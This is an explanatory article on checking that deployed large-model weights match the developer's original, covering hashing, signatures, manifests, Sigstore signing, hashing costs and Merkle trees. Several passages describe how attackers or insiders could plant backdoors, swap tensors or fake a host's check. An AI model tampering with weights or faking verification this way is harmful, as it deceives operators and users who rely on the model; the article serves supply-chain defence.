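# Verifying the Integrity of Large Model Weights Before Deployment

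## What is being checked, and against what

A neural network's weights, or parameters, are a very large set of numbers whose values are set during training. Together with the architecture (the fixed plan of operations that turns an input into an output), they determine what the model computes. To run a large language model, an operator copies its weights from where the developer published them to a machine with graphics processors (GPUs) and loads them to answer queries. Verifying the weights means confirming, at some point in this process, that the copy matches what the developer produced.

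Engineers have long checked ordinary software by computing a short fingerprint of a file and comparing it with a published one. Models are harder to check, partly because their files can run to terabytes and the fingerprint takes a while to compute. They also can't be checked by reading them. Google called a model "an uninspectable collection of weights" when it announced a software library for signing models. A reviewer can open a suspicious program and follow its instructions, but can't spot tampering in a model the same way, because a matrix with a few thousand slightly altered values looks like any other matrix.

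### How a model sits on disk

Model weights are stored as tensors, which are named arrays such as one matrix of one layer. Many open models use a file format called safetensors, described on the Rust documentation site docs.rs. The first 8 bytes of the file hold a number N, and the next N bytes are a plain-text header that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape, and the positions where its data begin and end. The weights follow the header. The example tensor in the documentation has the shape 1 × 16 × 256 and holds 16-bit numbers, so its data take up 4,096 × 2 = 8,192 bytes.

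Developers divide a large model into several such files, called shards. On Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, one user's copy of a model from the Kimi family has 64 shards, many of them 9.81 GB. The copy also includes a 23.6 MB index file, which records which shard holds each tensor, and Python files that define the architecture. A model's folder normally also contains a configuration file, for settings such as the number of layers, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces (tokens) and gives each piece a number.

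The small files in a model release matter as much as the large ones. Amazon (2026) released Ergo, an open-weight model, in December 2026. Each of its layers contains 256 sub-networks known as experts, and every token passes through eight of them, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. In models of this design, the number of experts used per token is typically set in the configuration file. Changing it from eight to four changes the model's behavior without altering any weights. Similarly, swapping the names of two tensors of the same shape and type in the header of a safetensors file leaves the weight data identical, but two parts of the network receive each other's weights. A check that covers only the weight data will pass both changes.

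Ergo also shows how large the files get. The size of the weights is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter, and Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters. Amazon offers it at three levels of precision, and the download sizes listed in eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* are close to what this formula gives.

| Precision | Bytes per parameter | 1.1 trillion × bytes | Download size in eTeknix |
|---|---|---|---|
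| 32-bit | 4 | 4.4 TB | no such version |
| 16-bit (BF16) | 2 | 2.2 TB | 2.22 TB |
| 8-bit (MXFP8) | 1 | 1.1 TB | 1.17 TB |
| 4-bit (MXFP4) | 0.5 | 550 GB | 626 GB |

The two smaller versions exceed the simple product of parameter count and bits per weight, partly because the MX formats store an extra 8-bit scale for every 32 weights. This brings MXFP4 to 4.25 bits per parameter, or 584 GB. The other 40 GB or so are probably tensors that Amazon kept at higher precision.

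The work required for a full check depends on a model's size in bytes, and a model with more parameters can take up fewer bytes. Hugging Face's model card *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters and MXFP4 weights. *Kimi K3 GGUF* (Hugging Face, 2026), a user's conversion of the model to another format, gives the size of the source as 1,453.8 GiB (1.56 TB). Kimi K3 therefore has about two and a half times as many parameters as Ergo but takes up about 30 percent less space than Ergo's 16-bit version.

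### Hashes, digests and signatures

The fingerprint comes from a cryptographic hash function, which maps data of any length to a short, fixed-length value called the digest. SHA-256, a very common choice, returns 32 bytes whether the input is an email or 2.22 TB of weights. According to *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), a paper on checking models with the GPU itself, such a function is useful for security because it is difficult to find two inputs with the same digest and difficult to work back from a digest to an input that produces it.

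The developer hashes the original weights to produce a reference digest, and the operator hashes the copy and compares the two digests. If they differ, the copy is certainly not identical to the original. If they match, the copy is identical unless someone has found a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same digest. Finding a collision takes around 2^128 attempts for an ideal 256-bit hash, and no one has published one for SHA-256. A single flipped bit and a wholesale replacement of the model both produce a digest unrelated to the reference, so the operator can't tell from a mismatch how much of the copy differs or where.

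All of this depends on having the right H(W). Hugging Face displays a SHA-256 digest for large files. Its page *K2 / model-00003-of-00027.safetensors*, for example, lists a digest beginning e23d53ee for a 4.86 GB shard. An operator who downloads that shard and computes the same value knows that the download arrived undamaged. But the digest came from the same site as the file, so an attacker who can replace the file there can replace the digest too, and the operator's comparison will succeed on the attacker's version. A reference digest protects against an attacker only if it reaches the operator by a route the attacker does not control.

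A digital signature lets the operator verify a digest that comes through an untrusted channel, including the site that hosts the model. The developer uses a private key to compute the signature from the digest. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but no one without the private key can feasibly produce it. (For a model of many files, developers usually sign a list of digests, called a manifest.) The operator still has to establish whose key it is. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project, describes a signature as a claim that this model has this digest, as attested by identity A. The operator first decides whether to trust A, and only then checks the signature.

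Google recommends Sigstore, a set of tools that ties each signature to an identity, such as a developer's login, and records it in a public log. If someone signs one version of a model for most customers and a doctored version for a single target, the log will contain a record of both, which helps only if somebody reads it.

These checks do not show that the original was safe. If an attacker plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that some chosen input triggers, before the developer computes the digest, every faithful copy of the backdoored model will match that digest. Google says its guarantee depends on the training infrastructure being trustworthy. The Coalition for Secure AI adds that signing alone does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. An insider could also alter the weights between the end of training and publication, so the Coalition wants them signed as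 early as possible and sees value in signing them again at publication.

Full-graph hashing covers all the model's parameters and its whole computation graph, which consists of the operations (multiply by this matrix, add, normalise) and the connections between them. Google's announcement cites "architectural backdoors" as a reason to include the graph. An attacker can inject these to add behaviours that appear only on specific inputs. If a backdoor changes the operations but not the weights, a hash of the weights alone will still match.

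Hashing every file in a model's folder comes close to full-graph hashing when the folder contains the architecture code, as the Kimi copy does. It falls short when the serving software uses its own implementation. Operators can run Ergo with vLLM or SGLang, two widely used serving programs, and such programs generally contain their own code for each architecture they support. Part of the graph is then outside the folder, so the operator has to hash the serving program too.

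### Four places to check

The file in storage is the easiest thing to check. Its bytes are in the same order as when the developer hashed them, and the operator can run the comparison at any time with standard tools, before committing any GPUs. The check adds a full read of the file, because the loader will have to read it again.

The operator can avoid that second pass by hashing the bytes as the loader reads them, so that the model receives the same bytes that were checked. But loaders often do not read a file from start to end. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* shows how to load a single tensor, or only a slice of one, which is useful when several GPUs share a model. A machine that reads only a quarter of each matrix cannot check that data against a digest of the complete file.

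The tensors can also be checked in GPU memory, even closer to the point of use. In some systems, this is the first opportunity to check them during loading. GPUDirect, a family of technologies from the chip maker NVIDIA, can move data from storage straight into GPU memory without passing through the CPU, so a program on the CPU cannot hash the data on the way. Gan and Ghodsi designed Sentry to work with such transfers. However, loading may rearrange the tensors, and their bytes then no longer match those in the file.

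A customer who uses the model through someone else's service has none of these options, because they have no access to the weight files and so cannot hash them. They can only send the model questions and compare its answers with those of a known copy. This test gives statistical evidence about the model's behaviour.

Wherever the check takes place, the data can change between being checked and being used. This interval is called the time-of-check gap. Suppose an operator hashes Ergo's 2.22 TB in storage, gets a match and starts the loader, which reads the files again. An automatic update could have replaced a shard in the meantime. An attacker who controls the storage server could also send the original bytes to the hashing program and altered bytes to the loader, so the digest would match even though the loader received altered data. The Coalition for Secure AI advises operators to verify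 immediately after downloading and ideally again just before loading the model from disk into memory. This shortens the gap but does not close it, because the loader still reads the files separately.

Checking the weights in GPU memory removes the risk from everything that happened earlier, but it does not cover later changes, and a server may keep answering queries from the same loaded weights for weeks. Gan and Ghodsi only consider tampering that happens before the model reaches GPU memory, and they assume that the user's machine, which runs the verification, is secure.

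### Why a copy may differ from the original

A failing disk, an interrupted download or a memory fault can accidentally corrupt the weights. Because these errors aren't designed to escape detection, even a simple checksum, a short value computed from the file, will catch nearly all of them. An attacker, however, could deliberately change the weights in a way that leaves the checksum the same.

Having the wrong version of a model is also usually an accident, but it is more confusing to investigate. Developers revise models after publishing them, so the user who converted Kimi K3 fixed one exact revision of the source for every download. A signature won't reveal that a release is out of date unless it also covers the version, because last month's release still has a valid signature. Differences in precision can cause the same confusion. Ergo's three versions each have their own set of files,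 and an operator who checks the MXFP4 files against the BF16 digests will see a mismatch on every shard of weights even though nothing is wrong.

Quantization, the conversion of weights to a lower precision, is often disclosed. The Kimi K3 conversion reduced the files to 864.81 GiB, and the page gives both the original and converted sizes. Quantization becomes substitution when a provider sells one version and secretly serves another. Providers have an incentive to do this because the quantized version can run on less hardware. For Ergo, Mint lists at least four of NVIDIA's GB300 GPUs for the MXFP4 version and 16 GPUs for the full BF16 version. A provider could also substitute a smaller model. Customers see only the answers, so they would struggle to notice either substitution.

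According to Gan and Ghodsi, an outsider can tamper with a model in transit from the developer to the hub (the site that distributes the model), at the hub, in transit from the hub to the user, or in the user's storage. The attacker may want to plant a backdoor that leaves the model performing normally until a trigger appears, so routine quality tests don't detect it. Gan and Ghodsi also cite research in which an altered pre-trained model exposes the private data of whoever later fine-tunes it. Verifying a signature when the model arrives detects tampering in transit and at the hub, as long as the attacker has no access to the signing key. The operator needs to check the files again after they have been in storage to detect tampering there.

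Insiders can tamper with a model without first having to steal access. In October 2024, ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who had "maliciously interfered" with the training of its AI models (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*, Fortune). Posts on Chinese social media claimed that the intern had injected code and altered parameters on a group of GPU machines, causing as much as $10 million in damage. ByteDance said the circulating figures, including a claim that 8,000 GPUs were involved, were "seriously exaggerated", and denied that the incident had affected its commercial projects or large models.

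Gan and Ghodsi mention this case among their reasons for verifying models regularly, ideally before every use. The case only partly supports their recommendation, because the intern interfered with training, and a reference digest computed when training ended would have been taken from the already sabotaged weights. Comparing digests detects an insider's changes to the weights only if they are made after the reference digest is computed and the insider cannot also replace that digest.

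The host, the company whose machines run the model, is best placed to fake the check. It controls the disks, the operating system and the hashing program, so it can report a match without computing anything. A developer or customer who does not trust the host needs evidence that the host cannot forge. One candidate is hardware attestation, a report signed by the processor that describes the software and settings a machine started with.

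## What it costs to hash every parameter

A digest that covers every parameter requires hashing every byte of the weights. One core of a modern processor runs SHA-256 at about 2 GB per second, so it needs more than 18 minutes for the 2.22 TB of Ergo's 16-bit version. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs call the cumulative overhead "prohibitive" for companies that update their models continually, and propose moving the hashing to GPUs. Whether they are right depends on how the time divides between hashing and reading the files, and on how often an operator repeats the check.

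### Why extra cores don't speed up a single file

SHA-256 processes a file from start to end in 64-byte blocks. Intel (2013) describes the steps in a guide for programmers. The function first pads the file to a multiple of 64 bytes and writes the file's original length into the last 8 bytes. It keeps a running state of eight 32-bit numbers, which starts at a fixed value. It expands each block's sixteen 32-bit words into 64, mixes these into the state over 64 rounds, one word per round, and adds the state from before the rounds to the result. The state after the last block is the digest.

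If mᵢ is block number i, sᵢ is the state after that block, and f is the work done on one block, then

sᵢ = f(sᵢ₋₁, mᵢ), and the digest is sₙ.

Cryptographers call this chain the Merkle–Damgård construction. A core can't finish block i until it has the state from block i − 1. If an operator gives the second half of a file to a second core, that core can't start until the first core has hashed the first half, because it needs the resulting state.

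A little of the work can happen early, because expanding a block into 64 words requires only the block itself. Intel's example code does this step alongside the rounds. The rounds have to run in order, though, and each 64-byte block takes 64 of them, or one per byte. A 554 GB file therefore takes 554 billion consecutive rounds. SHA-256 takes 2.05 clock cycles per byte for long inputs on a recent Intel laptop chip, according to the cryptography benchmark site bench.cr.yp.to. That is about two cycles per round, or 2 GB/s at a clock speed of 4 GHz.

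The limit applies to each file separately. Up to 64 cores can work on the Kimi copy at once, each hashing a different shard. The limit matters most when a model comes as one enormous file, or when a signing tool feeds all the files through a single hash. Gan and Ghodsi describe Sigstore as working in this second way. (A developer can also cut a large file into chunks and publish a digest for each.)

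### Hash rates and the rest of the machine

Many processors have special instructions for SHA-256. One of Intel's performs two rounds at once, and Intel designed the set to speed up the hashing of "a single buffer of data", where more cores don't help. The GitHub user mcmilk (2022) timed different implementations on the same chips in *SHA2 Benchmarking Repo*. The results are printed without a unit, but they are consistent with megabytes per second. The table gives the fastest result without SHA instructions and the result of a standard implementation that uses them, each on one core.

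| Processor | Without SHA instructions | With SHA instructions | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Ryzen 7 5800X | 686 MB/s | 2,281 MB/s | 3.3× |
| Intel Core i3-1005G1 | 396 MB/s | 1,234 MB/s | 3.1× |
| ARM Neoverse-N1 | 410 MB/s | 1,827 MB/s | 4.5× |
| Apple M1 | 357 MB/s | 2,196 MB/s | 6.2× |

On the Ryzen chip, the hashing rate hardly changes between inputs of 1 KB and 4 MB. Hashing time is therefore roughly proportional to input size, so it's reasonable to scale these figures up to whole models.

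Some published SHA-256 figures are much higher because they add together the speeds of many cores, each hashing its own data. The *OpenSSL* page on OpenBenchmarking.org, which collects test results from users, lists averages of 75 to 108 GB/s for 64-core AMD Zen 4 processors. One of these processors would still hash a single file at around 2 GB/s. Intel's older Cascade Lake chips, which lack the SHA instructions, average only 9.2 GB/s in total with 48 cores.

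A single core is also slower than nearly everything else the weights pass through on their way to the GPU. The next table shows how long each part would take to handle 554 GB, which is somewhat less than Ergo's 4-bit download. The drive, network and PCIe rates are nominal, and real systems are usually slower.

| Part of the path | Rate | Time for 554 GB |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 on one Ryzen core, without SHA instructions | 0.69 GB/s | 808 s |
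| Network storage over a 10-gigabit link | 1.25 GB/s | 443 s |
| SHA-256 on one Ryzen core, with SHA instructions | 2.28 GB/s | 243 s |
| One fast NVMe drive (solid-state storage) | 7 GB/s | 79 s |
| Network storage over a 100-gigabit link | 12.5 GB/s | 44 s |
| PCIe 5.0 with 16 lanes (the link to a GPU) | 63 GB/s | 9 s |
| CPU memory | 100 GB/s | 5.5 s |
| GPU memory, NVIDIA RTX A6000 | 768 GB/s | 0.7 s |

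The CPU memory figure comes from Spoczynski and Melara, and the GPU memory figure from Gan and Ghodsi. Spoczynski and Melara give 32 GB/s for PCIe 5.0, but that is roughly the one-way rate of PCIe 4.0.

Spoczynski and Melara attribute slow CPU checks partly to memory bandwidth, which they put at around 100 GB/s for CPUs and 1 TB/s or more for GPUs. Bandwidth can't be the main problem when one core does the hashing. A core hashing at 2 GB/s uses about 2 percent of the CPU's bandwidth, and with faster memory it would still have to compute the same rounds in sequence.

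### What a check adds to loading

Let S be the size of the weights, r the rate at which the machine reads them, and h the rate at which it hashes them. A well-written program reads the next piece of a file while it hashes the current one, so the check runs at the slower of the two rates:

- Separate check, then load: S / min(r, h) + S / r
- Check during loading: S / min(r, h)

The first formula has an extra term because the loader has to read the files again. With S = 554 GB, r = 7 GB/s and h = 2 GB/s, hashing takes 554 / 2 = 277 seconds and reading takes 554 / 7 = 79 seconds. These rates are illustrative, chosen to resemble those of one fast drive and one core with SHA instructions.

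| | Hashing on one core (2 GB/s) | Parallel hashing (faster than the drive) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate check, then load | 356 s | 158 s |
| Check during loading | 277 s | 79 s |
| Load without any check | 79 s | 79 s |

With one core, checking during loading saves only 79 of the 356 seconds. With parallel hashing, loading and checking together take no longer than loading alone. Four cores at 2 GB/s each can keep up with the drive. Without SHA instructions, at the Ryzen's 0.69 GB/s per core, 11 cores would be needed. The total amount of hashing is still about 277 core-seconds at 2 GB/s, but several cores share it and most of it happens while the drive is reading.

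On slower storage, such as a 10-gigabit link delivering 1.25 GB/s, even one core can hash the weights faster than they arrive, so faster hashing would save no time. Checking the weights during loading adds nothing to the 443-second load time, while a separate check doubles the total to 886 seconds.

The formulas assume that reading and hashing overlap, which isn't always true. The example code in Spoczynski and Melara's paper reads the entire file into memory, hashes it on a GPU, and then has PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, open the same file again. With hashing on one CPU core instead, at the rates above, this sequence would take 79 + 277 + 79 = 435 seconds and would also leave a time-of-check gap.

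Spare memory can make the second read much faster. Operating systems keep recently read files in unused memory, so a server with a terabyte free could hold all 554 GB after the check and load the model from there. On a machine with less memory, the operating system may have discarded the start of the model by the time the check reaches the end.

### The published figures

Sigstore has published some of the clearest measurements, though its developers ran each test only once. They compared hashing a model sequentially with splitting it into 1 GB pieces and hashing those in parallel across processors. On a cloud machine with 48 virtual CPUs and 200 GB of memory, verifying the largest model, the 14 GB Falcon-7B, took 11.8 seconds sequentially and 1.8 seconds in parallel.

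Verifying an 8 KB file took about 0.6 seconds, so about that much of each figure is overhead. Subtracting it leaves rates of about 1.25 GB/s and 12 GB/s. The first is plausible for one core running SHA-256 with SHA instructions. The second is faster than most single drives, so the files were probably already in memory, although Sigstore doesn't say. Split into 1 GB pieces, a 14 GB model uses only about 14 of the 48 virtual CPUs, and a larger model could use more. At these rates, hashing 554 GB would take about seven and a half minutes or 47 seconds, if storage could supply the data fast enough.

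The developers ran the same tests on a machine with 2 virtual CPUs and 4 GB of memory. Both methods took about two minutes for Falcon-7B, a rate of 0.12 GB/s. The model was too big to stay in memory, so the machine had to read it from storage, which was probably the bottleneck. Sigstore's *Model Transparency* (2023), the project's overview page, describes performance on large models as "very good" and lists only the parallel results from the large machine. That description is fair for a well-equipped server, but the parallel method was no faster on the small machine.

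Gan and Ghodsi report much slower hashing. GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, took them "up to 26 seconds" to hash on a CPU, depending on the algorithm. The weights come to 6.4 GB at 4 bytes per parameter, though the paper lists the model at 8.6 GB, so the slowest rate was only 0.25 to 0.33 GB/s. This is surprisingly slow, because their test machine has an AMD processor of the same generation as the Ryzen 7 5800X, which would take three or four seconds with SHA-256 at 2.28 GB/s.

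The 26-second figure probably comes from a slower algorithm. Gan and Ghodsi don't say which algorithm took 26 seconds, but they also tested BLAKE2B and SHA3, and they note that SHA-256 on the CPU benefits from the special instructions. The figure is a good reason to check a hash function's speed before choosing it, but it isn't a reliable basis for estimating how long SHA-256 would take on a larger model.

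Spoczynski and Melara's largest estimate is that a company with 10,000 variants of a model, averaging 50 GB each, would need 50 to 100 hours of sequential computation to hash them all with SHA-256. The variants add up to 500 TB, so the estimate implies a rate of 1.4 to 2.8 GB/s, which agrees well with the measurements of single cores. At that rate, each variant takes 18 to 36 seconds. The total is so large because it assumes that one core hashes all 10,000 in turn. The variants are separate files, so the company could hash them in parallel. Sixteen cores could finish in about three to six hours if the storage could supply 22 to 44 GB/s.

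The same paper says elsewhere that a 100 GB model can take "several minutes" and that models approaching 1 TB can take more than "tens of minutes". At the rates behind its 50-to-100-hour estimate, 100 GB would take 36 to 72 seconds and 1 TB would take 6 to 12 minutes. The longer times fit a processor without SHA instructions, which takes just over four minutes to hash 100 GB at 0.4 GB/s. Both sets of figures could be right, but only for different machines.

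### Replicas, checkpoints and variants

Busy services run the same model on many servers, called replicas. If each replica has its own drive and cores, twenty can check their copies in the same time as one. If they share storage, checking can take longer because they also share its bandwidth. Suppose twenty replicas start together and each reads 554 GB from a store that can deliver 25 GB/s in total. Reading the weights once takes 443 seconds, and checking them in a separate pass adds at least another 443.

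The delay is most noticeable with autoscaling, where a service starts new replicas automatically as demand rises. In the example with one drive and one core, a separate check raises the wait for a new replica from 79 seconds to 356. If the replica has eight GPUs that sit idle for the extra 277 seconds, each start wastes about 37 GPU-minutes. A service with 100 starts a day would lose about 62 GPU-hours daily. It could avoid some of this waste by checking the files before it reserves the GPUs, but customers would still wait for the new replica.

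Training runs also produce checkpoints, copies that developers save at intervals so they can resume after a failure. Checkpoints can be much larger than the finished weights because they often include extra data that training needs. According to Gan and Ghodsi, saving GPT2-XL takes 34 seconds, so a 26-second hash would add about three-quarters to the pause if training had to wait for it. Usually, the hash can run in the background instead. Hashing a 554 GB checkpoint at 2 GB/s takes 277 seconds, so doing it once an hour uses less than 8 percent of one core's time.

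How much an operator has to hash for each fine-tuned variant depends on the fine-tuning method. Some methods change the weights directly and produce another complete copy, which the operator has to hash in full. Others, such as LoRA, leave the original weights alone and store the changes as a small set of additional parameters, so the operator can verify the base model once and hash only the small file for each variant. The manifest should also record which base model each variant belongs to, because applying correct LoRA parameters to the wrong base produces a different model.

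Operators can also avoid repeated hashing by caching the result, which means recording that a file passed and skipping the check the next time. They then miss any change made after the first check. Many programs decide whether a file has changed by looking at its size and modification date, but a disk error can alter the data without changing either, and an attacker with enough access can reset the date. Spoczynski and Melara point out that the cache also becomes a target, since an attacker who can write "passed" next to a file doesn't need to defeat the hash.

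Caching makes more sense if the files can't change after the check, for example because the storage system doesn't allow overwrites. The operator then relies on the storage system and its administrators, which may be acceptable protection against accidents and outsiders but is weaker against insiders.

### When "prohibitive" is the right word

If a server loads a model and runs it for two weeks, even the slow option, a separate check on one core, adds only 277 seconds, about 0.02 percent of that time. The operator has little reason to skip a full hash or to build anything complicated to speed it up.

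Spoczynski and Melara have a real problem in mind, since serial hashing could reasonably count as prohibitive for a service that has to start replicas within a minute or two. In the example above, it makes loading take 3.5 to 4.5 times as long, and longer still on processors without SHA instructions. But most of the delay comes from using one core and reading the files twice, and an operator can change both while still hashing every parameter. In the example, hashing on four cores while the files load brings the loading time back to 79 seconds. This requires suitable software and reference digests that match the pieces being hashed, but not necessarily a GPU.

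A full check has to read every byte, because it can't detect changes in data it doesn't read. This adds no work for the drives when a server is about to load the whole model, since the loader has to read all of it anyway. It does add work when the files would otherwise go unread, as in a nightly check of a model already running in GPU memory or an audit of those 10,000 variants when most are unused. At 7 GB/s, reading all 500 TB takes about 20 hours, however fast the hashing is. The company can spread the work over more drives or accept a check that leaves some of the data unread.

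## Splitting the weights into chunks: digest lists and Merkle trees

The developer cuts the weights into chunks at agreed points, hashes each chunk separately and signs a list of the digests. The operator checks the signature, cuts its copy at the same points, hashes the chunks and compares each digest with its entry in the list. Both can hash many chunks at the same time on different cores, because no chunk's hash depends on another's. With SHA-256, 16 cores can hash 554 GB in 17 seconds if the data reach them at 32 GB/s.

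Changing a chunk without changing its SHA-256 digest is as hard as doing the same to a whole file, but a badly designed list of digests is much easier to attack.

### What each entry has to record

Suppose Amazon published one digest for each of Ergo's tensors, without the tensors' names. An attacker could then swap the weights of two experts, and every digest the operator computed would still appear in the list. The same attack works on two chunks of a single matrix if the list doesn't fix their order.

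The file's length needs checking too, because an operator who hashes only the ranges in the list won't notice anything appended after the last one. Loaders for some formats ignore extra bytes, but PyTorch normally saves models as zip archives, and a zip file's table of contents is at the end, so an addition there can change what the loader finds. Hashing whatever chunks are present and looking each one up in the list is also a mistake, because a file missing its last hundred chunks will pass.

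Each entry therefore needs the name of the file or tensor and the chunk's starting position, length and digest. The signature has to cover all four, and the operator has to confirm that the copy contains everything in the list and nothing else. Mihai Maruseac, a Google engineer who leads the development of a model-signing tool, warned in a note on the tool's code that other verification programs might not check that all the digests are present, and could then miss a renamed file, two swapped file names or a deleted file.

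### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

Maruseac's tool implements OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way to sign all of a model's files, including the configuration and tokenizer, as one unit. The signature is detached, or stored in a separate file beside the model, so signing doesn't change the model's own files and the format works with any kind of weight file.

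Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the three layers of the signature file. The innermost layer is a statement that lists the path and digest of every file. The next is an envelope that holds the statement and its signature. The outermost layer, a Sigstore bundle, adds what the operator needs to check the signature. This can be a public key, a certificate chain or, if the developer signed with Sigstore, a short-lived certificate and the details of an entry in Sigstore's public log.

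Verification then takes three steps, according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025):

1. The operator names the identity or key to trust, and the tool checks the signature over the statement.
2. The tool hashes the files on disk and builds a new manifest from them.
3. The tool compares the new manifest with the signed one and reports a failure if they differ anywhere.

Red Hat's engineers tried this on a small IBM Granite model. They signed the folder, deleted its configuration file and reran the check, which failed.

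The certificate in the bundle is valid only long enough to sign one model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that operators can still verify the signature years later, because the log entry proves that the developer signed while the certificate was valid. A developer who signs this way has no long-lived private key for an attacker to steal.

Red Hat compares the manifest with two older methods. If the developer signs each file separately, an attacker can combine files from different releases, for example last month's tokenizer with this month's weights, and every signature will be valid. The developer can instead sign the whole model as one block of data. Verification then doesn't require loading the entire model into memory, although Red Hat says it does, because SHA-256 needs only one 64-byte block at a time. Red Hat also objects that a small edit forces the developer to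 sign everything again. With a manifest, the developer still has to sign again after any change, but only has to rehash the files that changed.

Sigstore version 1.1.1 gives each of a model's files, or each piece of a file, its own digest. Gan and Ghodsi described an earlier design that fed all the files through a single hash.

### Who signs, and with whose key

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its model catalogue, since March 2025. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, a user checks a model by installing the open-source tool, downloading the model and its signature, fetching NVIDIA's certificate and running one command. The certificate comes from the same NGC service as the models, so users should confirm it once through another source and keep that copy.

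NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them. One of the signed models in the catalogue is Meta's Llama 3.1, at 131.43 GB. The signature shows that NVIDIA published these files, but whether they match what Meta trained depends on how NVIDIA obtained and converted them.

IBM signs Granite models with the same tool, and its *signature verification* instructions tell users to require the identity granite.preview@ibm.com. The verification command also excludes two Git paths. Files under an excluded path have no protection, so an operator should never exclude anything the loader reads.

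The status of OMS at Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, is less clear. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) states that engineers integrated OMS into Kaggle, but it describes an experiment and a prototype. In the prototype, users upload models as usual, and the site automatically signs each one under the uploader's identity, checks the signature, and displays the result.

This is convenient, but users must then trust the hub instead of the author. The Coalition for Secure AI says that signing means the risk of a malicious hub altering a model is "completely eliminated". That is true when developers sign on their own machines. If the hub signs during upload, an attacker inside the hub could alter the model first and then sign it in the author's name. The log would record the signature, but the altered version might be the only one logged, so an author checking the log would see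 nothing unusual unless they compared the logged digest with their own.

### Where to cut

The Coalition suggests one hash for a small model, a hash per file for medium and large ones, and hashes of portions of files for the largest. Hashing each file requires no agreement about where to split the weights, and when a hub offers the same model in several formats, operators can check only the files they use. But if the hash of one of the 9.81 GB shards of the Kimi copy doesn't match, the operator knows only that the error is somewhere in that shard.

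Splitting files into fixed-size pieces gives every core the same amount of work and narrows down where an error is. It can sometimes also let a machine that loads only part of a matrix check that part. Sigstore's tool supports these pieces and calls them "file shards", which are different from the shards into which developers divide a model.

In an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix of 16-bit weights stored row by row, each row takes 16 KiB, so a 1 MiB chunk holds 64 rows and the matrix spans 128 chunks. A machine that loads a quarter of the rows can check them by reading only 32 chunks, or 33 if the chunk boundaries don't line up with the rows. A machine that loads a quarter of the columns needs 4 KiB from every row, so it has to read all 128 chunks to check its share.

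Dividing by tensor follows the structure of the model instead of the file. llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary computers, includes a tool for this called *llama-gguf-hash*. It hashes each tensor in a GGUF file (llama.cpp's own format), then all the tensor data together, and prints a line for each with the digest, the file name and the tensor name. A user can check the overall digest first and go through the tensors only if it fails. Because the digests don't depend on how the tensors are arranged in files, they should also stay the same when a model is repackaged from 64 files into 32.

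The tool leaves the file's metadata out of the digest so that the digest stays valid when someone corrects a description. But the metadata also holds the tokenizer and the model's settings, so the check misses changes to those. The tool's default function, xxh64, is only a checksum. The check command uses the strongest function in the manifest, which is xxh64 if the manifest was made with the default settings, so the check then detects accidental corruption but not attacks. Users who want protection against attackers have to choose SHA-256 and get the manifest from a source they trust, since the tool doesn't sign it.

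Tensors also range in size from a few kilobytes to several gigabytes, so one huge tensor can keep a single core busy after the other cores have finished. Sigstore's tool does not yet support tensors.

Hugging Face lets the data decide where to cut. Its storage system, Xet, was built for machine-learning files, and Hugging Face's *xet documentation* describes how the uploading program splits a file into chunks of variable size and uses their digests to avoid storing the same chunk twice. Denis (2026), in *XET*, gives the exact rule. The program keeps a 64-bit number h and updates it for each byte b of the file:

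h ← 2h + T[b], keeping only the last 64 bits

T is a fixed table of 256 numbers. The program ends a chunk when the top 16 bits of h are all zero, which happens at about one byte in 65,536. It never cuts before 8 KiB and always cuts at 128 KiB. On random data, the average chunk is about 62 KiB, close to the 64 KiB target.

Doubling h pushes each byte's contribution out of h after 64 more bytes, so a cut depends mainly on the data just before it. If a developer adds 100 bytes to the header of a 9.81 GB safetensors shard, every weight moves by 100 bytes, and with fixed 1 MiB chunks nearly all 9,356 digests change. With Xet's rule, the cuts after the first chunk or two usually move with the data, so the remaining digests stay the same.

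This saves storage and downloads when versions share long stretches of data. It helps less when checking a copy that is supposed to be identical, because fixed cuts work just as well and don't require an extra calculation over every byte to decide where to cut. The chunks are also small, so 554 GB would produce about 8.7 million of them.

### Building a Merkle tree

Splitting 554 GB of weights into 1 MiB chunks (1,048,576 bytes) produces 528,336 digests. At 32 bytes each, they take up 17 MB, or 0.003 percent of the model's size. That is a small download for an operator checking the whole model. But the signature covers the whole list, so someone who wants to check a single chunk needs all 17 MB before they can trust that chunk's digest.

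A Merkle tree removes this requirement by hashing the digests together in pairs until one is left. Let H be the hash function, cᵢ chunk number i, and ‖ the joining of two pieces of data. The developer first computes a leaf for each chunk, then a parent for each pair:

- Leaf: Lᵢ = H(0 ‖ cᵢ)
- Parent: P = H(1 ‖ left child ‖ right child)

For four chunks, the leaves are L₀ to L₃. The parents are P₀ = H(1 ‖ L₀ ‖ L₁) and P₁ = H(1 ‖ L₂ ‖ L₃), and the root is R = H(1 ‖ P₀ ‖ P₁). The developer signs R, which depends on every byte of all four chunks.

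To prove that c₂ belongs to the model, someone with the full tree sends the chunk with an inclusion proof, which consists of the sibling digests L₃ and P₀. The operator hashes the chunk to get L₂, hashes L₂ with L₃ to get P₁, hashes P₀ with P₁ to get R, and compares R with the signed root. The chunk's position determines the order of the digests at each step. Position 2 is 10 in binary, so reading from the right, the 0 puts L₂ on the left of its pair and the 1 puts P₁ on the right. If an attacker sends c₃ and its proof in place of c₂, the operator hashes the digests in the wrong order and the result doesn't match the root.

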